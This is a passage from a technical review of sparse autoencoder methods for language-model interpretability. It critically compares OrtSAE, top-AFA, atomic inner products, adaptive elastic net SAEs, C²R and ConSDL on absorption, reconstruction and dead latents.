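The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens of web text and eight values of L0 from 25 to 130. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on layer 20 of the same model and layer 20 of Llama 3 8B. On layer 12, OrtSAE explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK and 2% more than Matryoshka SAEs. OrtSAE changed the model's next-token probabilities by nearly the same amount as BatchTopK did. In OrtSAE, the average cosine between a decoder direction and its closest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in BatchTopK SAEs, and close to the value for random directions.

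At an L0 of 70, the effects on the features were larger than the effect on reconstruction:

- Absorption fell by 65% compared with traditional SAEs.
- Composition fell by 15%.
- The number of distinct features rose by 9%.
- Scores for removing spurious correlations rose by 6%, while sparse probing, RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation stayed about the same.
- Automated interpretability scores were comparable to those of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

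The drop in composition is the least convincing of these. Korznikov and colleagues measured it with a meta-SAE, a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). A meta-SAE is trained to reconstruct each decoder direction of another SAE from a few shared parts. Leask and colleagues found that many latents decompose into interpretable parts. But directions that barely overlap have few parts in common, so a penalty on overlap should lower measured composition even if the latents' meanings don't change.

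The drop in absorption is better evidence, because that test measures which latents fire on labelled tokens. The drop is also large compared with the small loss of explained variance. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by a similar amount, according to Korznikov and colleagues, but take about 50% more computation to train than traditional SAEs.

With an L1 penalty, some absorption would probably remain under any penalty on squared cosines. In the earlier two-latent example, absorption of degree δ gives the latents a cosine of δ/√(1 + δ²). For small δ, absorption reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to δ but increases the overlap penalty only in proportion to δ², so a small enough δ always lowers their sum. OrtSAE uses BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty, so this argument does not apply to it directly.

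### Interventions on single latents

Miller and colleagues used the plain penalty for another purpose, which was to change one concept in a model's reasoning and leave the rest alone. Suppose something downstream reads each latent by projecting onto its direction. Raising latent j by δ then changes the reading of latent k by δ(dⱼ · dₖ), and the squared side effects add up to

δ² Σ (dⱼ · dₖ)², summed over all k ≠ j.

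Miller and colleagues prove that the average gap between the intended and actual output is at most a multiple of this sum, plus a term for interference already present before the intervention. The plain penalty directly reduces this sum. The sum's average over latents cannot fall below δ²(m/n − 1), which is 27.4δ² for 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The bound is therefore loose even for the best possible dictionary, but a real encoder's threshold would remove most of these tiny readings.

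They started from a published TopK SAE of this size, placed after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, and fine-tuned it on maths word problems with k = 20 and λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. To save computation, they applied the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step, so any given pair of latents was penalised about once every 4,000 steps. They then froze the decoder and fine-tuned the language model to run on the SAE's reconstructions.

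Overlap fell steadily as λ rose. Neither accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, nor interpretability changed significantly. When another language model had to match a latent's description to one of five text snippets, it succeeded 37 to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

These results do not show how λ affects reconstruction error. Miller and colleagues measured the penalty's effect on task accuracy, and the language model could adapt to any extra error while they fine-tuned it around the SAE. At the largest λ, the SAE used only about two thirds as many latents as it did without the penalty. This suggests that reconstruction may have worsened, since a smaller working dictionary usually reconstructs less accurately.

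The interventions swapped each of 12 latents that represent male first names for each of the others in 30 maths problems, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the model's answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% at the largest λ, with no significant change in how often the answer was right. The new name also appeared more often as λ increased in Llama 3.2 1B, which suggests that the effect is not specific to one SAE.

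Including the right name is a test of whether the intervention worked. Whether it left everything else alone is a separate matter, and here the evidence is mixed:

| λ | Share of the original answer preserved | Change in which latents fire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The share preserved is the length of the longest token sequence common to the answers with and without the swap, divided by the length of the original answer. A higher share is better, as is a smaller change in latents. Only the strongest penalty improved on using no penalty, and only slightly. The two weaker penalties did worse on both measures.

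A further test swapped animals and locations. The paper reports that the penalty preserved more of the original text for locations, but its figures show no gain there (0.898 without the penalty and 0.894 with the strongest one). The score did rise for animals, from 0.761 to 0.819.

### Matching the length of the code to the activation

If decoder directions were nearly perpendicular, the length of an activation would also reveal how long its code should be. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, use this to choose the number of active latents for each activation, instead of fixing k. If x = Dz and the directions have length 1, then

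‖x‖² = zᵀDᵀDz = ‖z‖² + Σ zᵢzⱼ(dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

If the decoder directions are perpendicular, the last sum is zero and ‖z‖ equals ‖x‖. The two lengths can differ a lot when the directions overlap. For example, if two latents have the value 1 and the rest are zero, ‖z‖² is 2, but ‖x‖² is 2.6 if the cosine between their decoder directions is 0.3 and 1.4 if it is −0.3.

Lee and colleagues bound the difference. If no absolute cosine exceeds ε and there are m latents, then

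|‖x‖² − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε(m − 1)‖z‖².

Their GPT-2 SAEs have 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions, so ε is at least 0.035 and the factor ε(m − 1) is at least 429, which makes the bound loose enough to allow almost any code length. Counting only the k active latents reduces the factor to ε(k − 1), but even with the best possible dictionary, this is below 1 only when k is at most 29. Matching lengths may still work as a rule of thumb, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

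The resulting design, top-AFA, sorts the latents by the size of their contribution and keeps the largest ones until the code's length is as close as possible to the activation's length (after subtracting an offset). If the activation has length 5 and the readings are 4, 3, 1 and so on, it keeps two latents, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. If all the readings are 0.5, it keeps 100. An extra loss term, (‖z‖ − ‖x‖)², trains the SAE to make the lengths match.

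The table compares reconstruction at roughly equal L0, shown in brackets for the baselines. For top-AFA, the figures are normalised squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Model and layer | L0 | Result | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 25–130 | Slightly less explained variance than BatchTopK | – | Baseline |
| Top-AFA | GPT-2, layer 6 | 315 | 0.132 | 0.026 (256) | 0.024 (256) |
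| Top-AFA | GPT-2, layer 6 | 1,110 | 0.029 | 0.00017 (1,023) | 0.00017 (1,024) |
| Top-AFA | GPT-2, layer 6 | 2,037 | 0.00016 | 0.00019 (2,044) | 0.00021 (2,048) |
| Top-AFA | GPT-2, layer 7 | 2,067 | 0.00023 | 0.00022 (2,045) | 0.00019 (2,048) |
| Top-AFA | GPT-2, layer 8 | 2,104 | 0.00021 | 0.00019 (2,045) | 0.00021 (2,048) |

Lee and colleagues conclude that top-AFA can outperform both baselines, because it had the lowest error of any SAE they trained on layers 6 and 8. But it did so at an L0 of about 2,000, which is more than twice as many active latents as the activation has entries. TopK reached an error of about 0.0002 with half as many active latents, and the remaining differences between designs are tiny, with no design consistently better. At lower L0, top-AFA did far worse. On layer 6, TopK with 32 active latents had half the error of top-AFA with 315.

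Top-AFA also needs tuning. Changing the weight of the extra loss term from 1/16 to 1/128 lowered L0 on layer 6 from 2,344 to 315, so this weight controls sparsity in place of k. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the weight and that they cannot yet explain why 1/32 works best. Their method also assumes near-perpendicular directions without enforcing them, so its poor results at low L0 are not evidence against an overlap penalty.

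### Which inner product should "orthogonal" refer to?

All these methods measure angles with the ordinary dot product. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, argue that this choice is arbitrary. In their account, a model's last activation h affects its output only through the products Wᵀh, where W is the matrix that turns activations into scores for the next token. Replacing h with Ah and W with (A⁻¹)ᵀW, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every product unchanged but can change the angles between activations. For example, if A keeps (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), the two perpendicular directions then have a cosine of 0.71.

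Hu and colleagues extend the argument to earlier layers, but it is not exact there, because language models rescale activations between layers according to their Euclidean length, and most choices of A change that length. This is some reason to treat the ordinary dot product as special, but the model's behaviour does not favour Euclidean right angles as strongly as the penalties assume.

They propose the atomic inner product instead:

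⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹v.

If D has as many independent directions as dimensions, they are all perpendicular and have length 1 under this product, whatever their ordinary angles. If D has more directions than dimensions, they can't all be perpendicular, so Hu and colleagues require only that the inner product of any two different directions not exceed a small ε.

That requirement is too weak under the paper's definition. With m directions in n dimensions, the squared lengths under this product average n/m, so the inner products can be small even for directions that coincide. For example, four copies of the same direction in one dimension have inner products of ¼ with each other. They pass the paper's test for unique codes with up to two active latents, even though the copies are interchangeable. Dividing each inner product by the two directions' lengths would solve this, since the copies would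 then have cosines of 1 with each other.

The same shrinkage affects their theorem that an SAE with a threshold can recover every code exactly. In the earlier example of three colours in a plane, the theorem's encoder outputs ⅔ for red when red is present alone with strength 1. A threshold of 0.5 satisfies the theorem's conditions and leaves this value unchanged, so the reconstruction is a third too short. The theorem therefore does not answer O'Neill and colleagues' result on the limits of one-pass encoders, although Hu and colleagues suggest it does.

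Evidence for the new atomic inner product comes from the angles between activations for 128 randomly chosen entities. The angles centred on 90 degrees when measured with this product, which was estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia activations, but not with the ordinary dot product. Almost any data would give this result, because the estimate rescales activations so that no shared direction dominates. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model is built from nearly perpendicular atoms.

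The paper reports that its JumpReLU SAEs explain 99.9% of the variance in activations, averaged over the layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while features from existing SAEs explain 48.8%. However, the activations came from about 20,000 named entities in a dataset of facts, not from general text. The paper gives its SAEs' capacity as "4×". If this means four times as many latents as an activation has entries, an SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 latents, or almost one for every two entities.

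An SAE with this many latents relative to its data could nearly memorise the data. In a grid of experiments on the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Hu and colleagues found high accuracy only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data. They infer that more data contains more atoms, but memorisation would produce the same pattern. The figure would be convincing if it held on entities left out of training, at a stated L0, and with any dominant direction removed. Even then, it would not be evidence for a geometric penalty, because they trained these SAEs without one.

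The choice of inner product still matters when using a penalty. Rescaling activations before training so that every direction has equal variance would make the plain penalty use an inner product much like the atomic one. It would also give low-variance directions much more weight in the reconstruction error.

### Do related features really overlap?

A more basic objection is that related features may lie close together in the model itself, in which case a uniform penalty would move their latents away from the right directions. Lee and colleagues found that published SAEs often contain pairs of directions with cosines above about 0.5, more than the number of latents requires. They see this as a sign that the decoders are unreliable, but features that are similar in the model would produce the same pattern.

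The cost of separating such features is easy to work out for one pair. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.6 and never occur together. If the SAE makes their latents perpendicular and turns both by the same amount, each latent is off by 18 degrees. An SAE with one active latent then loses 10% of the squared length every time either feature occurs. With two active latents it loses nothing, because each feature lies between the two latent directions. In general, the loss with one latent is (1 − √(1 − c²))/2 for a cosine of c:

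| True cosine | Squared length lost with one latent |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 28% |

Moderate overlap is therefore cheap to remove, but near-duplicates are expensive.

One reply is that the penalty is one term in the loss, so a pair of latents can keep its overlap if separating them would raise the reconstruction error more than it would lower the penalty. The small loss of explained variance in OrtSAE is consistent with this. But explained variance is an average, so it would hardly change if the penalty distorted the directions of a few thousand rare features.

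Two decoder directions may overlap because they share a component that should have its own latent. For example, the directions for two dog breeds might have a cosine of 0.6 because each is the sum of a common "dog" direction and a perpendicular direction for the breed. Three perpendicular latents can then reconstruct both breeds exactly, with two active at a time instead of one. If the model uses "dog" separately, this dictionary is more informative. If it doesn't, the SAE activates an extra latent for a direction that has no meaning of its own. Reconstruction error and L0 can't distinguish these cases, but intervening on the shared direction alone could.

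Most artificial tests can't settle the matter either, because their true features are perpendicular, which favours the penalty. The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Nelson and colleagues in which the true directions overlapped more. The penalty made codes more consistent but reconstruction slightly worse. It applied only to the latents with the strongest activations, so a penalty applied equally to all latents could distort more.

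Some designs encourage only certain directions to be perpendicular. The hierarchical SAE in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between the encoder direction of one top-level latent and the decoder direction of another. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that features at different levels of a hierarchy should be close to perpendicular, while features at the same level may overlap. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, so the directions it selects for one activation tend to be nearly perpendicular, but the dictionary as a whole does not have to be.

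## Is it better to regularise the activations, or only features that fire together?

OrtSAE and the plain overlap penalty depend only on the decoder directions, so they push two latents apart whether or not the two fire together. A constraint can instead depend on the latents' values. Adaptive elastic net SAEs regularise the values of all latents. C²R penalises the activity of latents with similar directions, and ConSDL penalises overlap only between latents that fire on the same input.

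Regularising all the values made reconstruction clearly worse on real language models, while the two more selective penalties had little or no measurable effect on it. But a penalty limited to latents that fire together cannot affect full feature absorption, because in full absorption the general latent never fires when the specific one does.

### Why overlap makes L1 codes unstable

In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue that overlapping directions cause dead latents, which they call feature starvation. They start from the best code under an L1 penalty and examine how far it moves when the activation changes slightly.

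Let the columns of D_A be the decoder directions of the latents that are active for a given activation. The active Gram matrix, D_AᵀD_A, contains the dot products between these directions. For two unit-length directions with cosine c, its rows are (1, c) and (c, 1), and its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. Its condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is 1 for perpendicular directions, 19 for c = 0.9 and 199 for c = 0.99.

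A small eigenvalue makes the code sensitive to small changes in the activation. If the activation shifts by a distance ε along the line in which the two directions differ, the code shifts by ε/√(1 − c). With c = 0.99, the code shifts ten times as far as the activation. If both latents equal 1, the activation has length about 2, and a shift of 0.1 changes the latents to about 1.7 and 0.3. The L1 penalty doesn't prevent this, since it subtracts the same amount from both latents.

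Silent latents can add to the problem. If a silent latent's direction overlaps with the active ones, a small change in the activation may switch it on. The Hoffman constant, which limits how far the best code can move for a given change in the activation, combines both effects. For a given set of active latents, Chaudhry and colleagues give its approximate size as

H ~ ‖D_SᵀD_A‖ / λ_min(D_AᵀD_A),

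where D_S holds the directions of the silent latents, ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, so the size of its weights limits how quickly its output can change. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that such an encoder can't match a code that changes very sharply with the input. Training then pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero, where the ReLU gives them no gradient, so those latents stay dead.

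The paper proves results about the stability of the best code, but it argues only informally that an unstable code leads to dead latents. This argument also doesn't explain dead latents in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. The paper attributes those to competition between similar latents, in which the same few keep winning.

### The adaptive elastic net loss

The adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE) uses the loss

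L = ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢzᵢ + λ₂‖z‖².

The squared term, λ₂‖z‖², raises the smallest eigenvalue from λ_min to λ_min + 2λ₂. In the example above, the code then shifts by ε√(1 − c)/(1 − c + 2λ₂), which is at most ε/(2√(2λ₂)), however similar the directions are. Chaudhry and colleagues prove the same bound for any dictionary and any number of active latents, as long as the weights wᵢ stay fixed.

The weights come from a running average gᵢ of each latent's value. After each batch, the method updates the average:

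gᵢ ← βgᵢ + (1 − β) × (mean of zᵢ over the batch).

It then averages gᵢ over the 5% of latents with the highest values to get a reference g_ref, and sets

wᵢ = (g_ref / gᵢ)^γ, limited to between 0.01 and 10.

A tiny constant added to gᵢ prevents division by zero. With γ = 0.5, a latent's weight is 1 if its average equals the reference, 2 if its average is a quarter of the reference, and the maximum of 10 if it is a hundredth or less. All weights stay at 1 for the first 4,000 training steps and then move gradually to these values, because a useful latent that starts badly might otherwise never recover.

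The weights are meant to remove shrinkage from busy latents and stop spurious latents from firing. But with γ = 0.5, even the busiest latents keep a noticeable penalty. To reach the minimum weight of 0.01, a latent would need an average 10,000 times the reference. This is impossible in the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, because the reference is an average over about 6,550 latents, including the busiest one. The weights still allow a lower λ₁ for the same sparsity, since the penalty on rare latents is up to ten times as large.

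The paper also describes the weights inconsistently. It attributes the SAE's more even use of its latents to a larger penalty on frequently active latents, but its formula gives those latents a smaller penalty. If the formula is right, the squared term is a more likely cause, because it penalises a value less when identical latents share it. If two identical latents share a value of 2 equally, their squares sum to 2, whereas one latent carrying the whole value gives 4.

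The weights also don't depend on which latents fire together. This weakens a further result, that large weights on silent latents stop them from switching on when the activation changes slightly. The result requires every latent that is silent on a given token to have a large enough weight, but many of these latents are often active on other tokens and therefore have small weights.

By another theorem, an idealised version of the method finds the correct set of latents and removes the shrinkage caused by L1. The theorem assumes that the running averages have already converged to the averages of an ideal code, in which every spurious latent is zero. The weights then already identify the correct latents, so the theorem is little evidence that training would find them. The ideal code is also subject to the squared penalty, which itself shrinks latents.

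### From artificial data to language models

Chaudhry and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations built from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time. In the hard version, all the directions shared a large component, so any two had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. The Pythia figures are averages over three runs.

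| Data | L0 (TopK / AEN) | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | about 16 | 0.470 | 0.507 | 97.7% | 40.9% |
| Artificial | about 32 | 0.547 | 0.665 | 96.5% | 41.0% |
| Pythia 70M | 16.0 / 18.2 | 0.680 | 0.632 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M | 32.0 / 33.9 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia 70M | 128.0 / 127.5 | 0.904 | 0.854 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
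| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 / 34.5 | 0.505 | 0.199 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 / 68.8 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 127.8 / 125.8 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

The AEN-SAE reconstructed better than TopK on the artificial data but worse on both language models. On Llama, it explained less variance with 126 active latents than TopK did with 32. That gap is too large to call the two methods competitive on Llama, though the paper describes the result as a different operating point that favours use of the dictionary over reconstruction.

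On artificial data, the AEN-SAE's advantage was over a TopK SAE that had collapsed. With 96.5% of its 1,024 latents dead, the TopK SAE had only about 36 working latents, and it had to use 32 of them to reconstruct each activation. When the artificial directions were nearly perpendicular, all the designs reconstructed about equally well, though the AEN-SAE did slightly worse.

The larger loss on Llama may partly come from the squared term. Chaudhry and colleagues tuned only λ₁ for Llama and kept λ₂ = 0.0001 from Pythia. They report squared error averaged over the entries of an activation. If the training loss is averaged the same way, the same λ₂ has eight times as much influence on Llama, whose activations have 4,096 entries instead of 512. By the loss formula, a latent that fires alone would then keep about 91% of its correct value on Pythia but only 55% on Llama. The averaging in the training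 loss is a guess, but the AEN-SAE did shrink activations on Pythia. At an L0 of about 128, the absolute values of its reconstructions' entries summed to 88% of the original total, compared with 95% for TopK.

### Dead latents and coherence in this comparison

Chaudhry and colleagues trained all the SAEs in these experiments without an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, so that the methods would use similar amounts of compute and have to avoid dead latents by themselves. But TopK SAEs normally include such a loss, because most of their latents can die without countermeasures, as Gao and colleagues found. The dead latents on Llama are therefore what one would expect from TopK without this loss.

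With the missing loss, TopK would probably have fewer dead latents, so the AEN-SAE's main advantage might disappear. TopK's reconstruction would probably improve too, because more of its dictionary would be in use. On Llama at an L0 of 32, TopK already reconstructed better than the AEN-SAE, with about 16,000 working latents against about 58,000.

The evidence on coherence is also mixed. At an L0 of about 32, the 90th percentile of coherence was lower with the AEN-SAE than with TopK on Llama (0.143 against 0.313), but higher on Pythia (0.628 against 0.329 in the paper's table, though the text gives 0.516 for the AEN-SAE). The tables mark lower coherence as better for Llama and higher coherence as better for Pythia, so the AEN-SAE counts as better on both models. The paper's argument about instability would favour low coherence in both cases.

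The largest cosine in the dictionary fell on both models, from 0.989 to 0.963 on Pythia and from 1.000 to 0.585 on Llama. But this figure depends on a single pair of latents, and on Llama it rose back to 0.989 at an L0 of about 126.

The AEN-SAE spread its activity more evenly across latents than TopK. At an L0 of about 128 on Pythia, the most active 10% of latents accounted for 48% of all firing, against 86% in TopK. The experiments did not test absorption or interpretability, so it is unknown whether this makes the features better. Some features occur in text far more often than others, so the latents in an accurate dictionary should not all fire equally often.

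### Penalising activity in similar latents

C²R, short for cross-sample consistency regularisation, acts on latents whose decoder directions are similar. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, wanted to stop an SAE from representing one feature with different latents on different inputs. Let Zᵢ be the list of latent i's values over a batch, and let ‖Zᵢ‖ be the square root of the sum of their squares. The penalty is

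L = (1/m) Σ ρᵢ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖), summed over all latents i,

where j is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to latent i's, and ρᵢ is the cosine between them, or 0 if it is negative.

Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 in four activations. If one latent represents it every time and a second latent stays at zero, the sum of their lengths is √4 + 0 = 2. If two latents with the same direction represent it twice each, the sum is √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. The L1 penalty is 4 in both cases, and L0 is also the same, so only the new term is lower when a single latent represents the feature.

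In this example the two latents never fire on the same activation, yet the term penalises them. The paper's abstract describes C²R as a penalty on co-activation, but the formula can penalise two latents that don't fire together.

The same term can discourage absorption. In the earlier toy model, on average 20 of every 100 activations have only the general feature and 5 have both it and the specific feature. If the decoder directions have length 1, full absorption lowers the sum of all latent values from 30 to 27.1, which reduces an L1 penalty. But it raises ‖Z₁‖ + ‖Z₂‖ from 7.24 to 7.63, which should discourage absorption.

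By itself, however, this sum favours partial absorption. In the toy model, it is lowest when the specific latent takes over a third of the general feature. Jin and colleagues derive the general condition. Let A be the sum of the general feature's squared values where it occurs alone, and B the sum of the specific feature's squared values. The penalty then discourages further absorption only once its degree exceeds

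1/(1 + √(A/B)).

In their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the median ratio A/B was about 82, which puts the turning point at about 10% absorption. They report that 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs were above their turning point. In the toy model, the factor ρ² removes the remaining incentive because ρ², and therefore the whole penalty, is zero when the two directions are perpendicular.

The factor also makes C²R partly an overlap penalty, because training can lower the loss either by reducing the values of similar latents or by moving their directions apart. The push on the directions is proportional to ‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖, so it is stronger for latents that fire often or strongly. OrtSAE pushes rare and common latents equally hard, which Jin and colleagues argue could drive a rare latent away from a correct direction before it has settled.

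### How C²R compares with OrtSAE

Jin and colleagues added C²R to BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained on 500 million tokens and saved computation with the same shortcuts as OrtSAE. These are the averages of five runs at an L0 of 100:

| Design | KL score | Absorption | Average cosine with closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.191 | 0.333 |
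| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.036 | 0.187 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.082 | 0.104 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.066 | 0.099 |

The KL score measures how closely the model's next-token probabilities match the originals when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. It is 1 minus the ratio of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) caused by the SAE to the divergence caused by replacing the activations with zeros. C²R lowered absorption by about two thirds with no loss on this score. The paper does not report explained variance, so the SAE's squared error could still have increased in directions that later layers hardly use.

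The advantage over OrtSAE is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for absorption overlap (0.047 to 0.084 for C²R and 0.062 to 0.102 for OrtSAE). Both methods penalise the average cosine in the last column, so that measure isn't an independent test of their features.

C²R had a larger advantage on other tests. Its score for removing spurious correlations was 0.105, against 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.035 for BatchTopK. For targeted probe perturbation, the scores were 0.023, 0.006 and 0.005. Matryoshka SAEs outperformed all three on both tests. Fewer than 1% of C²R's latents were dead, compared with 4.6% of OrtSAE's.

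The results on larger models come from layer 20 and an L0 of 100. On Llama 3 8B, C²R lowered absorption from 0.147 to 0.041, compared with 0.098 for OrtSAE. Its KL score was 0.9858, against 0.9860 for BatchTopK. On Qwen3-8B, absorption was already low at 0.007, and C²R reduced it to 0.002. The KL score fell from 0.9889 to 0.9874, so about 14% more of the divergence remained.

In a sweep on Gemma, absorption fell steadily as C²R's penalty weight rose from 0.1 to 10, but the KL score dropped from 0.9629 to 0.9521 between weights of 5 and 10. Jin and colleagues chose 5 because it was the strongest setting that did not harm fidelity, which partly explains why C²R shows no loss of fidelity. At a weight of 1, C²R had more than twice as much absorption as OrtSAE. They report no similar sweep for OrtSAE, so better tuning might account for some of C²R's lead.

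Two ablations tested the parts of the formula that make it selective:

| Version | KL score | Absorption | Average cosine with closest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full C²R | 0.9629 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| All pairs instead of closest neighbours | 0.9439 | 0.026 | 0.566 |
| No weighting by similarity | 0.8439 | 0.052 | 0.433 |

Both changes reduced absorption slightly further but harmed the model's predictions. Without the similarity weighting, the remaining divergence was about four times as large. This is the most direct evidence that applying the penalty selectively protects fidelity. But removing a restriction also makes the penalty stronger overall, and the paper does not show whether either version would do better with a smaller weight.

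C²R also worked with other designs. In an ordinary TopK SAE, it lowered absorption from 0.268 to 0.075 and raised the KL score slightly, from 0.9620 to 0.9627. When added to OrtSAE, it lowered absorption only from 0.061 to 0.052. This smaller drop suggests that the two methods largely remove the same overlap.

### Penalising only pairs that fire together

Choi, Lim and colleagues propose a penalty that does depend on latents firing together. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), they use it as part of Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which aims to make separate training runs agree. ConSDL has no trained encoder. It repeats the following steps during training:

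1. For each activation, it finds a code that minimises half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm. It does this with FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the code to lower the error, subtracts a small amount from every latent and sets negative values to zero.
2. It keeps the same active latents but recalculates their values without the L1 penalty, which removes shrinkage.
3. It holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary to lower the reconstruction error and the overlap penalty.

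For every latent j that is active on input i, let sᵢⱼ be its largest cosine with another latent active on the same input. The overlap penalty is

L_sim = average of (sᵢⱼ − μ)², over all cases where sᵢⱼ exceeds μ.

The margin μ exempts moderate overlap from the penalty. With a margin of 0.5, a pair of latents with a cosine of 0.4 adds nothing to the penalty, however often the two fire together. A pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds 0.16 each time one latent is the other's closest active neighbour. Similar pairs that never fire together also add nothing, so the penalty does not affect features that are close in the model but mutually exclusive, such as two dog breeds.

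The code uses a steeper version of the formula:

−log[1 − ((s − μ)/(1 − μ))²/(1 + δ)],

where δ is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. With the same margin, cosines of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99 give penalties of about 0.04, 1.0 and 3.2. This version therefore pushes mainly against near-duplicates. To save time, the search for a closest active neighbour covers only the 32 most similar directions in the dictionary.

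This choice of pairs resembles the effective interference of Costa and Tolooshams, which is also zero for latents that never fire together. But their measure depends on the latents' values, while ConSDL only checks whether both are active.

### What the co-active penalty changes

Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL with and without the overlap penalty, and recalculated the values after FISTA in both cases. They used dictionaries with 12,288 latents for the language model Pythia-160M and the image model CLIP, and adjusted λ to bring L0 close to 128. A latent counts as duplicated if its direction nearly matches another's, and the duplication measure is averaged over four cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9. Agreement is measured across three separate training runs.

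| Model | Overlap penalty | L0 | Duplicated latents | Agreement of dictionaries | Agreement of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | No | 108 | 3,191 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | Yes | 110 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CLIP | No | 116 | 5,564 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| CLIP | Yes | 130 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

On Pythia-160M, explained variance was 0.92 without the penalty and 0.93 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. The penalty removed the duplicates, which had made up about a quarter of the dictionary, but at this sparsity freeing those latents had no measurable effect on reconstruction.

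A penalty on latents that fire together can remove duplicates because exact copies always fire together under FISTA. The algorithm starts every latent at zero and treats identical directions identically, so it gives both copies the same value.

Duplicate latents had inflated agreement between runs without the penalty, so adding the penalty slightly lowered the scores, seemingly contrary to the purpose of ConSDL. After Choi and colleagues removed latents with cosines above 0.6, agreement without the penalty fell to 0.79 on Pythia-160M and 0.78 on CLIP, about the same as with it.

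Recalculating the latent values improved reconstruction much more than the geometric penalty did. Without either, explained variance on Pythia-160M was only 0.69, and 9,767 of the 12,288 latents were dead. Recalculating the values solved this problem completely, while adding only the penalty raised explained variance to 0.72 and left 8,652 latents dead.

One test used artificial data that combined 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. Keeping a trained TopK SAE's dictionary fixed and replacing its encoder's codes with FISTA's raised explained variance from 0.81 to 0.92. When the data had 12,288 true directions, TopK learned a poor dictionary, and better codes raised explained variance only from 0.40 to 0.42.

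On real activations, ConSDL reconstructed about as well as ordinary SAEs, but did not consistently beat the best of them. This fits the small gains that Engels and colleagues obtained by replacing the encoders of Gemma Scope SAEs. ConSDL is also slow. With the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, it took about ten times as long per token to train as TopK, and about 22 times as long to compute codes afterwards. FISTA took up most of the training time, and the overlap penalty took up about a fifth.

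ConSDL's features improved on some measures but not all. Across 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity, its codes agreed between runs 13.3% more than those of the strongest baseline, but its dictionaries agreed only 1.9% more. In sparse probing on Pythia-160M, ConSDL scored 0.73 with one latent, compared with 0.72 for TopK, and 0.78 with five, compared with 0.80. These comparisons test the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

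### Finer features or fragments?

The papers on the two selective methods also differ on what makes a good dictionary. Jin and colleagues count it as a failure when an SAE splits "mathematics" into separate latents for algebra and geometry, and they designed C²R to prevent this. Choi and colleagues present similar splits as a strength. A ReLU SAE on CLIP had one latent for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related ones, which responded to things like bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

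These five latents had pairwise cosines of about 0.5 and often fired on the same images. They may be separate features, or they may be fragments that share a "beer" direction that has no latent of its own. They reappeared in separate training runs, which rules out random noise but not a consistent tendency of the method to split features. Intervening on the shared direction would be a better test, as in the earlier example of two dog breeds.

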